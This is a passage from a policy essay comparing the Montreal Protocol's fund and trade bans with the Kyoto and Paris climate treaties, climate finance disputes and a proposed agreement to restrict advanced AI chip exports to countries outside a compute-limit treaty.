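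The remaining CFC trade also favoured established producers. The treaty let them keep making CFCs for developing countries after their own cuts began, at up to 10 and later 15 per cent of their 1986 production. India's CFC manufacturers wanted to export to the same customers. *The phase continues* (Down To Earth, 1995) reported that industrialised countries were backing an Australian proposal to outlaw those exports. It also reported that India had received just over $10 million from the fund, against an expected total of $2 billion. That total was more than three times Gandhi's estimate five years earlier, so neither figure is a reliable measure of what India needed.

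The Hindu article says that DuPont and the Japanese company Daikin later made windfall profits from their patented substitutes. The claim is plausible, but the article gives no figures. India joined the treaty anyway and kept its commitments, as the article emphasises. India's own HFC production later grew, so foreign companies did not keep the market to themselves forever.

The ozone treaty therefore shows that late developers can accept a rule that enriches incumbents. In this case the incumbents' governments also paid much of the bill, and Indian companies could keep making refrigerators with a different gas. In Hurd's terms, India seems to have accepted the rule more out of self-interest than because it believed the rule was fair. The resentment lasted, and more than 20 years later the article in The Hindu used the dispute over money and patents to argue against adding HFCs to the treaty.

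### How much the fund explains

Zhao and Ortolano give the fund most of the credit for China's decision to join and call it the dominant incentive for complying. Their evidence includes interviews with Chinese officials. The planning commission opposed the treaty because it feared slower growth, and the chemical ministry feared that imported substitutes would close new factories. The ministry in charge of refrigerators wanted to join so that its companies could keep exporting. The ministries eventually agreed that China would sign only if the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid.

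The money also changed how the Chinese government worked. To get it, China had to write a national plan, set up an office to run it and report its use of the chemicals every year. The office had more than 40 employees by 1999, when the whole environment agency had about 200.

But money alone did not produce cuts. In 1996 China exceeded its own voluntary targets by 94 per cent for production and 65 per cent for use, even though it had received grants for several years. Some ministries had an incentive to overstate their industries' use of CFCs to qualify for more money. The central government had also left out the local environmental offices that normally enforced its rules. It brought them in from 1997, and China met its first binding limit, the 1999 freeze.

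At about the same time, the fund began to finance whole industries instead of one factory after another. It paid in yearly instalments, which a country received only if it met that year's target. China first used this approach in 1998 for halons, and its production and use of them fell. The two reforms came within about a year of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

Critics have focused on the donors. DeSombre and Kauffman called the fund a "partial success story" in the title of a 1996 study. Zhao and Ortolano cite that study for the view that developed countries slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified the treaty. If so, the donors treated the fund mainly as a way to get those countries to ratify. The evidence from later decades is less damning, because donors renewed the fund every three years and eventually increased it.

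The fund now pays for cuts in HFCs as well. It has approved first-stage plans worth $174.5 million in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and HFC use in developing countries began to fall in 2023. The fund may have contributed to the fall, but the years used to set most of these countries' baselines had also just ended, so high use no longer raised their baselines.

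Cheaper substitutes would have reduced CFC use somewhat even without a fund. A factory that converted in 2005 could buy chemicals and equipment that companies in rich countries had already tested. Zhao and Ortolano acknowledge that compliance cost China little compared with what action on climate change would cost. The fund probably mattered most early on, when substitutes were expensive and China and India were still deciding whether to join. Later, it probably made compliance faster and easier more often than it determined whether countries complied.

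The fund and falling prices were not enough to end CFC use in China's foam industry. More than 1,000 small foam makers received no grants in the 1990s, and many did not know about the fund or the cuts. The industry's use of CFCs and similar chemicals kept growing until 1997. Two decades later, some Chinese foam makers were still using illegal CFC-11 because it cost less than the legal substitutes. The fund had never promised to cover that difference beyond a transition period.

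## Cutting off trade with countries that stay out

The ozone fund made it cheaper to join the Montreal Protocol, and Article 4 of the treaty put economic pressure on countries that stayed out. It required members to stop trading CFCs and halons with non-members, and later to stop buying many goods containing those chemicals from them. A compute treaty could similarly restrict the supply of AI chips to countries that accept the limit.

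### What Article 4 banned

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as later amended, required members to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members in January 1990 and to stop exporting to them in January 1993. A refrigerator company in a non-member country with no CFC factory could then buy CFCs only from other non-members, while its competitors in member countries had years to switch away from them.

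The ban later covered products too. A list that took effect in May 1992 included refrigerators, car air conditioners, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and most aerosols. Members had a year to stop importing these goods from non-members if they contained CFCs or halons. The treaty also provided for a possible ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, from electronics to frozen food. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), experts advised against this in 1993 because the cost of detection would far outweigh the benefit, and the members took their advice. CFCs used to clean a circuit board, for example, leave no trace that an inspector could find.

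A meeting of the members could allow trade to continue with a non-member that kept to the treaty's limits, applied the trade bans itself and submitted its data. In principle, the bans therefore penalized countries for using the chemicals rather than for refusing to sign, although the members decided which countries qualified for the exemption.

Exporting countries also had a reason to persuade their customers to join. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when they calculated their use of the chemicals. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member was counted as using 100 tonnes under the new rule, compared with 80 under the old one.

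A country that had joined the treaty could still be cut off from trade in a particular chemical, because it counted as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it had not accepted. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty but only 72 had ratified the 1992 Copenhagen Amendment, so many members still counted as non-members for some chemicals.

### How a country's best choice can flip

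The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that states usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to make cooperation serve those interests. A ban on trade with outsiders can do this once enough countries have joined, because an outsider loses more trade when more of its customers are members.

Suppose a country exports refrigerators to ten equal markets and earns $20 million a year in each. Joining the treaty would cost its industry $90 million a year, but a fund might pay $60 million of that. If the country joins, it can still sell to all ten markets, but if it stays out, it loses every market that has joined. The example leaves out the benefit of protecting the ozone layer, because one mid-sized country's choice hardly changes how much ultraviolet light reaches its people.

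| Markets that have joined | Yearly loss from staying out | Yearly cost of joining, without and with the fund | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $90 million; $30 million | Stay out |
| 1 | $20 million | $90 million; $30 million | Stay out |
| 2 | $40 million | $90 million; $30 million | Join only if the fund pays |
| 4 | $80 million | $90 million; $30 million | Join only if the fund pays |
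| 5 | $100 million | $90 million; $30 million | Join either way |
| 10 | $200 million | $90 million; $30 million | Join either way |

Joining becomes the country's best choice once five markets have joined, or just two with the fund. The fund and the trade ban therefore strengthen each other, since each country that joins for the money makes the ban more costly for those still outside.

If outsiders retaliate, more markets must join before it is worthwhile for the country to join without the fund. It would take eight if every market still outside the treaty stopped buying refrigerators from members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that a promise not to retaliate is hard to believe, because governments hold back from tariffs mainly when they expect a response.

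The example also has two stable outcomes. If nobody has joined, no country wants to go first, and if everybody has joined, no country wants to leave. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world use of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

A laboratory experiment gives some reason to think people can reach the better outcome. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015), groups of five people could choose a game in which staying out always paid 5. Joining paid 2 to someone who joined alone and 2 more for each other person who joined, up to 10. In every group that chose this game, all five members joined. But when the organisers lowered the top payment to 8, only half the groups switched to it. The rest kept playing a game that offered up to 10 but gave each player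 a reason to free-ride. Governments might likewise reject a workable treaty in favour of a less enforceable one that would bring larger benefits if every country complied.

Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that the ozone treaty's trade ban was believable because it prevented leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. Cutting off an outsider would have protected both the members' own industries and the ozone layer.

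### Did the ban bring developing countries in?

South Korea is the strongest case for the trade ban. Its factories made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates also put the cost of switching well above what it could expect from the fund. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992. The main threat to electronics was a possible ban on goods made with CFCs, which members decided against the following year, so South Korea may have joined partly to avoid a penalty that was never imposed.

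The timing for other countries suggests that money mattered more than the trade ban. Members had stopped importing CFCs from outsiders in January 1990, but few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined by the London meeting that June. Membership rose quickly after the meeting created the fund. China and India had been holding out for the money, and India's companies sold mostly at home, so a foreign import ban could not hurt them much.

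The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the trade ban, the fund and the other reasons for joining. But it gives a plausible order of events in which the fund brought in China and India, and the ban then made joining worthwhile for almost every other country because so few markets remained outside.

Economists who have studied when countries ratified the treaty disagree about whether governments influenced one another. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled ratification as a decision that each government revisits every year. Barrett and Dannenberg cite this research as showing that the trade ban led some countries to join because others had. But Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners, and concluded that most acted independently.

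That finding counts against Barrett's argument but does not refute it, because a country's largest trading partner might have bought its oil or coffee, which the treaty did not affect, while a smaller partner bought its refrigerators. Sandler and Murdoch raise a different challenge in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*. They found that the CFC cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with each country pursuing its own interest, and that national income explained much of the difference between countries. Their study covers the years before the import ban began, so it is more useful for explaining why rich countries acted early than why poorer ones joined later.

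Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries opening up to trade tended to ratify the treaty's later amendments faster. This is consistent with exporters having more to lose from exclusion, but governments that sign trade deals may simply be more willing to sign other agreements too.

The ban probably mattered a good deal to exporters like South Korea and to the countries that joined late, but it probably could not have brought in China and India by itself.

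### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union uses a different kind of trade measure for climate change. Since January 2026, its importers have owed a charge on the carbon dioxide released in making foreign steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser and hydrogen, and in generating imported electricity. The charge is based on the price European factories pay in the EU's carbon market, minus any carbon price already paid where the goods were made. It rises gradually until 2034, as the EU stops giving its own factories free permits. Before the charge took effect, the EU exempted companies that import no more than 50 tonnes of most of these goods a year, and postponed the first sale of the certificates importers use to pay it to 2027.

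If the European carbon price were €80 a tonne and the charge were fully phased in, an importer would owe €160 on a tonne of Indian steel whose production released two tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the steelmaker had already paid a carbon price of €30 a tonne in India, the importer would owe €100. An exporting country can therefore keep some of the money by taxing carbon itself.

India and China object that the EU imposed the charge on its own authority. They regard it as protectionism and say it ignores the climate-treaty principle that all states must act, but not equally. Russia began a WTO case against the EU in May 2025, and the BRICS leaders rejected such charges as "unilateral and discriminatory" at their July summit in Rio de Janeiro. Barrett and Dannenberg read past WTO rulings as more favourable to measures that countries agree on than to those one government imposes.

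The United States considered something similar in 2009, when the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have allowed the president, with the approval of Congress, to make importers buy emission permits. The bill, which never became law, would also have required an annual report on whether China and India had adopted standards at least as strict as America's. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett warned that if the United States decided alone when to restrict trade, the restrictions would lack legitimacy and could easily start a trade war.

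Barrett gives two reasons why the ozone ban was easier to accept. The fund paid developing countries' extra costs, so joining was meant to leave them no worse off than if they had stayed out and faced no penalty. Every member also had a voice in the process that produced the ban. By contrast, the Indian government has no vote on the EU charge, the revenue goes to European public budgets, and the scheme has no equivalent of the ozone fund to pay for cleaner furnaces for Indian steelmakers.

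The history of the ozone treaty only partly supports Barrett's account. Most developing countries had little say in the original Article 4 because they played little part in the early negotiations. They gained real influence in London, where they also won the fund, and most became willing to join at that point. The ban also rarely hurt anyone, since nearly every country joined, whereas European importers owe the carbon charge on every shipment it covers. This difference in who bears the burden may partly explain why the two measures were received differently.

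Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) tested experimentally whether it matters who decides to link trade to a common goal. Groups that needed a majority to impose the link tried it less often than groups in which a single player could impose it on everyone, but they were more likely to get everyone to cooperate and did better overall. The players had no history of colonial rule or trade disputes. Such a history would probably make real governments more sensitive to a rule imposed by someone else.

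A charge on imports can change a country's policy even if that country opposes it. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025 while continuing to oppose the EU's carbon charge on imports. It had domestic reasons for the extension, but another reason was that the EU deducts carbon prices already paid in the exporting country.

### Denying chips to countries that do not join

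Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not participate and comply with safety standards for frontier training. An international AI agency would set the standards and check that countries followed them. A country could regain access to the chips by meeting the standards. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not meet international safeguards.

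The agreement would begin with a register of where advanced chips go. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could supply the first version. Auditors would then make random checks, and manufacturers would build controls into the chips. One control would time a chip's reply to a coded message, since a chip smuggled from Europe to China would take slightly longer to reply. Another would stop a chip from working properly unless it kept receiving a digital certificate. Members would not use access to chips to make other countries join until the last stage.

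Belfield's proposal does not set a compute ceiling, but members could make accepting one a condition of supplying chips to a country. The proposal would then work somewhat like Article 4. In the refrigerator example, a country had little reason to join until several of its customers had. But advanced chips come from so few places that the threat of losing access to them would be serious as soon as the suppliers agreed among themselves.

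In 2024 Belfield counted only one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain, but six to 59 manufacturers for each item that the main nuclear suppliers' group controls. The chip supply chain companies were in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. India and South Korea could make their own CFCs in 1990, but an Indian AI programme today has no domestic source of chips like the H100. Stockpiling chips would not help for long, because each new generation makes the previous one less competitive.

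Exclusion would work much better with a high compute limit than with a low one, because a country could keep using chips it had already bought unless they contained remote controls. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP within days, but many of its chips would have failed or become obsolete before it reached 10^27. Denying new chips would therefore limit a programme's growth but not stop an existing cluster from breaking the strictest proposed limits.

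### Joining for the chips

Saudi Arabia might accept a compute limit it thought unfair, because its data centres need a new generation of chips every few years. It might stop accepting the limit once it could buy those chips elsewhere.

Belfield acknowledges that critics could say the agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly allows some countries a dangerous capability and denies it to others. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent losing access. Belfield replies that export controls already affect the whole market, and that an agreement would at least give countries such as China a way to have them relaxed. This argument was more persuasive in September 2024, before the US government announced and then abandoned chip quotas for most of the world. A Gulf state that can now negotiate its own purchases would probably see membership as a new condition on something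 it already has.

The comparison with the ozone fund is also less favourable than it looks, because access to chips does not compensate a country for accepting limits. The fund gave an Indian refrigerator company a grant towards the cost of changing its factory. A country that joined a chip agreement would get permission to buy chips at the market price. If it could already buy them freely, joining would leave it with the same chips and fewer permitted uses. The agency Belfield proposes would also share AI's benefits, which could provide compensation.

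Because there are so few suppliers, their threat to cut off trade is strong, but they have a weak claim to speak for other countries. Five governments could put the agreement into effect without consulting India, Brazil or any African country. Barrett describes a similar problem in climate policy. When Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council, many countries outside the Council were angry because they thought the issue belonged in the General Assembly, where each of them had a vote.

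Article 4's exemption suggests one way to reduce the resentment. Suppliers could sell chips to any country that kept to the limit and let inspectors verify this, even if it did not sign a treaty led by Washington. India could then comply without appearing to endorse an American-led order. Deciding which countries qualify would be fairer if all the members did it together, as they did under the ozone treaty, rather than the five suppliers alone.

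### Other ways to get AI

The threat would be weaker if a late developer could buy chips from China. In 2024 Belfield thought Chinese self-sufficiency was years or even decades away, but an excluded country could still use Chinese chips that were worse than the best American ones. If each ran at a third of the speed of an H100, a government could replace 10,000 H100s with about 30,000 Chinese chips, though it would need more electricity and more complicated engineering. Chinese companies would compete for the same chips, so China might have few to export at first. Even a small supply would help a country like Pakistan more than it would help a Gulf state that wanted hundreds of thousands.

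China's position therefore matters more than that of any other country outside the supplier group. Belfield expects the AI agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, because of US-Chinese rivalry and fears of espionage. Chinese manufacturers could then sell chips to any country the suppliers excluded. If China instead helped to run the agreement, as Scher and colleagues propose, an excluded country would have almost nowhere to buy advanced chips in quantity. Late developers would find the threat of exclusion almost impossible to resist, and they would have even more reason to see the treaty as an arrangement between the United States and China.

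Open models also make it easier to stay out. An excluded country could download a capable Chinese model and adapt it on the chips it already had. It couldn't train a frontier model, but its hospitals, banks and ministries could keep using AI. The country would still need new chips eventually, especially if millions of people used the model every day, so open models would mostly delay the effects of exclusion. Better training methods would have a similar effect by letting a country do more with older hardware. Belfield accepts that the case for the proposals would be much weaker if such methods advanced far enough, or if developers could train large models across many scattered sites.

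The suppliers might also stop refusing to sell. An order for 100,000 H100s would be worth about $3 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give. While chips are scarce, sellers that refuse such an order can sell to someone else and lose very little. If supply caught up with demand, Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for exceptions, and a government that expected this might wait instead of joining.

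## Country lists and self-chosen pledges: the climate treaties

Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country qualified for extra time if it used little enough CFC per person. The first climate treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, instead had two lists naming the countries that had to do more than the rest. The lists hardly changed over the next two decades, while China became the world's largest emitter of greenhouse gases. In 2015, governments stopped relying on the lists to set targets and let each country choose its own.

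### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Under Article 3 of the convention, members should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every country must act, but rich countries must act first and do more. Supporters defend the principle by citing past emissions, ability to pay and the right to develop, which do not always put the burden on the same countries.

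Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so today's warming comes from emissions that have built up since the Industrial Revolution. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) cites estimates that the United States produced 29.3 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions between 1850 and 2002 and 25 European countries 26.5 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent for China and 2.2 per cent for India. Sunstein suggests that one could treat these emissions as a kind of tort, a harm for which the person who caused it owes compensation.

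One objection is that most of the people who burned the coal did not know it was harmful, and most of them are dead. A defender can answer that their descendants still enjoy the wealth it produced, or can start counting emissions from around 1990, when governments knew of the harm. The later starting date weakens the case for exempting China, because so much of its growth came afterwards.

If obligations depend on ability to pay rather than blame, Qatar and Singapore should do a great deal, although neither has emitted much in total, and Russia should do less than its past emissions suggest.

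The right to develop concerns what a treaty may fairly require of poor countries. Britain and the United States grew rich on coal and oil, and a government that still has to bring electricity to its villages can object to a rule that stops it from doing the same. The convention describes economic development and ending poverty as developing countries' "first and overriding priorities". The objection is close to Chang's complaint about the ladder. It was most persuasive when coal was the cheapest way to make electricity, and it is somewhat weaker where solar power costs less.

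### Two lists and a conditional duty

| List | Countries | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I | Members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, plus Russia and much of Eastern Europe | Adopt policies to limit emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000 |
| Annex II | The OECD members only | The same, and help to pay developing countries' costs |
| Neither | Everyone else, including China, India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia | Report emissions and have a national climate programme |

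The aim for 2000 was not binding, because the United States had resisted numerical limits.

Under Article 4 of the climate convention, how far developing countries carried out their commitments would "depend on the effective implementation" of rich countries' promises on money and technology. Negotiators had put a similar clause into the ozone treaty two years earlier, but the climate convention didn't specify how much money rich countries would provide, and it didn't give comparable protection to countries that went unpaid.

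Members could move a country from one list to another only if that country approved. Turkey was on both lists because it belonged to the OECD, although it was poorer than several countries that were on neither. It stayed out of the convention until the members agreed in 2001 to take it off the list of payers. Few countries had a reason to ask to be added to a list. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but neither moved to Annex I.

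### Targets for the listed countries

When the members held their first annual conference, in Berlin in 1995, few rich countries were on course to return to their 1990 emissions levels. The conference adopted the Berlin Mandate, under which members would negotiate numerical limits for the Annex I countries and no new commitments for anyone else. The members had thus decided which countries would have targets before anyone had worked out what the targets would cost.

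The US Senate objected in July 1997, five months before the negotiations ended. It voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any treaty that would seriously harm the US economy, or that would set limits for the United States without also setting scheduled commitments for developing countries "within the same compliance period". The sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

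In Kyoto that December, negotiators gave the listed countries targets that added up to a cut of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. The United States was to cut by 7 per cent, the European Union by 8 and Japan by 6, while Australia, Norway and Iceland could increase their emissions. American negotiators had asked the larger developing countries to accept limits at some future date, but those countries refused.

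Some of the targets were very easy to meet. Russia had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, but its economy had shrunk so much that by 1997 it emitted only 70 per cent of that. It could sell the unused part of its allowance to countries that exceeded their targets.

President Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, writing that it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. Kyoto came into force without the United States in 2005.

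Meanwhile the lists were going out of date. By Sunstein's figures, China produced 10.6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide in 1990 and 14.1 per cent in 2003. It overtook the United States a few years later and now produces close to a third, but Kyoto never limited its emissions.

### Did the exemption sink Kyoto?

The Senate and Bush both gave the exemption for developing countries as a reason for opposing Kyoto, and it is the most familiar explanation for the treaty's failure in the United States. But in 1988 the Senate had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, which would have failed the Byrd-Hagel test because, as Sunstein notes, it also did not require cuts from developing countries in the same period as developed ones.

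The treaties differed in two large ways. The ozone exemption had a ceiling and an end date, whereas Kyoto's had neither, and the ozone cuts were much cheaper. Sunstein thinks the difference in cost explains most of what happened. He relies on estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who expected Kyoto to cost the United States $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits. Compared with the ozone treaty, that was about $313 billion more in costs and $3.6 trillion less in benefits.

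These figures do not fully separate the effect of cost from the effect of the exemption. The benefit was small partly because emissions would keep rising in the exempt countries. Their absence also raised the cost. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the American bill would fall to $91 billion if companies could buy emission permits anywhere in the world. Even then, the benefit to the United States would have had to be more than seven times as large to cover the cost. Including China and India would have improved the deal, but on these numbers it might still have been a bad one for the United States.

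The numbers were open to dispute. An early Clinton administration estimate put the extra energy cost at $70 to $110 a year for an average family, while an industry-funded study put the total cost at $2,700 per household. Magraw (2008), a reply from the president of the Center for International Environmental Law, argues that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. That is a good reason not to use the $12 billion figure to judge whether the United States should have joined, but it is a weaker objection to Sunstein's explanation, which only requires that senators believed the treaty would cost a lot and achieve little.

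Another vote fits the cost explanation. In 2003 the Senate rejected, 55 to 43, a bill to cap American emissions at their 2000 level. The bill applied only to the United States, so it exempted no other countries, although senators may still have worried about Chinese competitors.

Barrett puts more weight on enforcement. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much under Kyoto had to make up 130 million tonnes in the next period. But its government would help negotiate the next target, so it could ask for an easier one or leave the treaty before the penalty applied. Weak enforcement cannot explain why the United States stayed out, because a country risks little by joining a treaty without real penalties.

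It does help to explain Canada's exit. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2003 they were 24 per cent above it. In December 2011 its government announced that it would leave, which it did without paying a penalty. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on credits from abroad, and complained that Kyoto did not cover the United States or China.

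Most members complied even though the rules gave them little reason to. Every country that stayed in the treaty met its target for 2008 to 2012, counting credits bought from other countries. The 2008 financial crisis helped by reducing emissions. In 2007 Sunstein had thought it highly likely that most EU members would miss their targets.

The expected cost was probably enough to turn the Senate against the treaty in 1997. The exemption gave senators a fairer-sounding reason to refuse, and because it had no end date, the treaty's supporters could not reply that it would expire by a set time.

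### From Copenhagen to Paris

The attempt to replace the lists began in Copenhagen in December 2009. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled most of a short accord among themselves. Under it, rich countries would enter emission targets in one table and developing countries would enter "actions" in another, and each government would choose its own. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected, partly because so few countries had drafted the text, and the full conference only "took note" of it. Even so, more than 80 countries, including China and India, submitted pledges within about a year.

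The Paris Agreement of 2015 turned this method into a treaty. Every five years, each member must submit a plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and each plan should go further than the last. Members must also report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to reach the targets they set for themselves.

The Paris Agreement kept the distinction between developed and developing countries but did not define either term or list the countries in each group. Developed countries should lead by cutting their total emissions, and they must provide finance. Developing countries may start with looser targets and move to cuts in total emissions over time, and those with little capacity get some leeway in reporting. Negotiators also added a phrase from a joint American and Chinese statement of 2014, so that members apply the old principle "in the light of different national circumstances".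 This allows the way the principle is applied to change with a country's circumstances, without anyone having to amend a list.

The final draft of the Paris Agreement stated that developed countries "shall" lead by cutting their total emissions. American lawyers thought a binding duty would need the Senate's approval, which President Barack Obama could not get. The organisers changed the word to "should" and said they were correcting a mistake.

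Far more members have targets under Paris than ever had them under Kyoto. Kyoto's second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, covered only about 15 per cent of world emissions and came into force on the last day of that period. By 9 November 2026, 163 members had submitted new plans under Paris, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the presidency of that month's climate conference. China, which refused even a future limit at Kyoto, has promised to cut its emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035.

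A government that sets its own target can also choose one that is easy to meet. In 2022 India promised to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 45 per cent between 2005 and 2030. If its economy grew by 6 per cent a year over that period, output would be 4.3 times as large, and total emissions could rise to 2.4 times their 2005 level without breaking the promise. George W. Bush had chosen the same kind of target for the United States in 2002. American emissions per dollar of output fell by 21 per cent between 1990 and 2004, while the country's carbon dioxide emissions rose by 19 per cent.

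### What the pledges add up to

Kyoto's negotiators set an emissions target for each country, so anyone could calculate the total in advance. Under Paris, analysts have to add up countries' pledges afterwards and compare the sum with what is needed to meet the agreed goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C.

UNEP measures the emissions gap every year. Its October 2026 findings, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), use a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP no longer thinks the world can keep warming below 1.5°C throughout the century.

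| Cut in world emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for that path | 18% | 45% |
| Result if countries carry out their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Even if countries also carry out the pledges that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the path, which is more than a quarter of the 58.4 billion tonnes the world emitted in 2025. They would be 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C.

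Current policies lead to warming of about 2.8°C by 2100. Full delivery of the pledges would reduce this to 2.6°C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from how little governments have promised rather than from failure to keep their pledges.

Some projections before the Paris Agreement put warming above 4°C. The agreement is not solely responsible for the lower projections since then, because solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. But UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and the regular pledges may have led some governments to adopt those policies.

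Binding targets alone would not have made Kyoto more effective than Paris. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100, because it covered so few of the countries where emissions were growing. Paris dropped Kyoto's fixed total for emissions cuts, but that total was small.

### The hundred billion dollars

At Copenhagen, rich countries also promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. In 2021 they mobilised only $89.6 billion. They met the target two years late, with $115.9 billion in 2022, as OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024) confirms. The delay fed distrust between rich and poor governments, according to changemakr.asia's *Rich nations meet $100bn climate finance goal*.

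Climate finance has kept growing since then. The latest total, for 2024, includes $30.5 billion of private investment that public money helped to attract, according to OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Low-income countries received only $9.6 billion of that total, or 7 per cent.

Members of the convention never agreed on exactly what counts as climate finance, so other groups have calculated it themselves. Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, matched public promises to the payments that followed. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026) estimates how much of the money amounts to a gift. About 65 per cent of the public money came as loans, many of them at market rates, and a loan repaid with full interest costs the lender little or nothing. Oxfam also reduces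 its estimate for projects only slightly related to climate change.

| What the count includes | Total for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Public money and the private investment it attracted (OECD) | $136.7 billion |
| Public money, mostly as promised (OECD figure cited by Rivera and colleagues) | $101.6 billion |
| Public money paid out (Rivera and colleagues) | $60.4 billion |
| Value to recipients as a gift (Oxfam) | $33–45 billion |

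The lower figures do not prove bad faith. A donor that promises money for a ten-year railway project will take years to pay it out, so payments lag behind promises whenever promises are growing. A market-rate loan can also be valuable to a government that could not borrow elsewhere. But an Indian or Kenyan negotiator can fairly say that donors met the target late by their own count and still have not met it by a stricter one.

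The ozone fund caused less lasting distrust than climate finance has, even though all the fund's budgets since 1991 add up to less than a twentieth of one year's climate finance. The fund's recipients had an equal say in how it spent the money, whereas climate finance comes through dozens of governments and banks, and the donors themselves decide how to spend most of it.

### Baku, Belém and Antalya

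In Baku in November 2024, the members set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all sources, which was closer to what developing countries had asked for. Finance would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year from its 2024 total to reach $300 billion by 2035.

India objected as soon as the conference president declared the decision adopted. Its delegate, Chandni Raina, called the sum paltry and the document an "optical illusion". She also complained that the president had not let India speak first. Climate decisions require consensus, which in theory gives each country a veto, but the president judges whether consensus exists. Under the ozone fund's rules, a majority of developing countries could have forced a vote and blocked the decision.

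Pledges toward the new goal are low so far. Gabbatiss (2026) found in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that donor governments had pledged $11.7 billion a year in public money for the next few years, compared with about $40 billion a year recently. Germany, France and Japan had not yet announced new plans, so the final figure should be higher. But according to Rivera and colleagues, countries that provided 64 per cent of direct government finance in 2024 have since cut their aid budgets or plan to.

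In Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the members called for money for adaptation to triple by 2035. Adaptation means coping with the effects of climate change, for example by building flood defences. The members did not specify which amount to triple. The target would be $104 billion if based on the $34.7 billion that developing countries received in 2024, or $120 billion if based on the roughly $40 billion that donors had promised for 2025.

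A year later in Antalya, Turkey, the members could not agree on the $120 billion figure. Carbon Brief, a specialist news site, reported in *NEW: Slimmed-down climate finance text lands* (2026) that one draft on finance shrank from 11 pages to two. The longer version had 123 sets of square brackets, which negotiators put around disputed words, while the shorter one had a single pair around the entire text. The members eventually adopted a weak decision on that item.

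The conference's main political statement, the Antalya Pact, failed. The EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours because it lacked a clear reference to moving away from fossil fuels (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung, writing for a network that supports developing countries, blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). They report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance and on the EU's carbon border charge.

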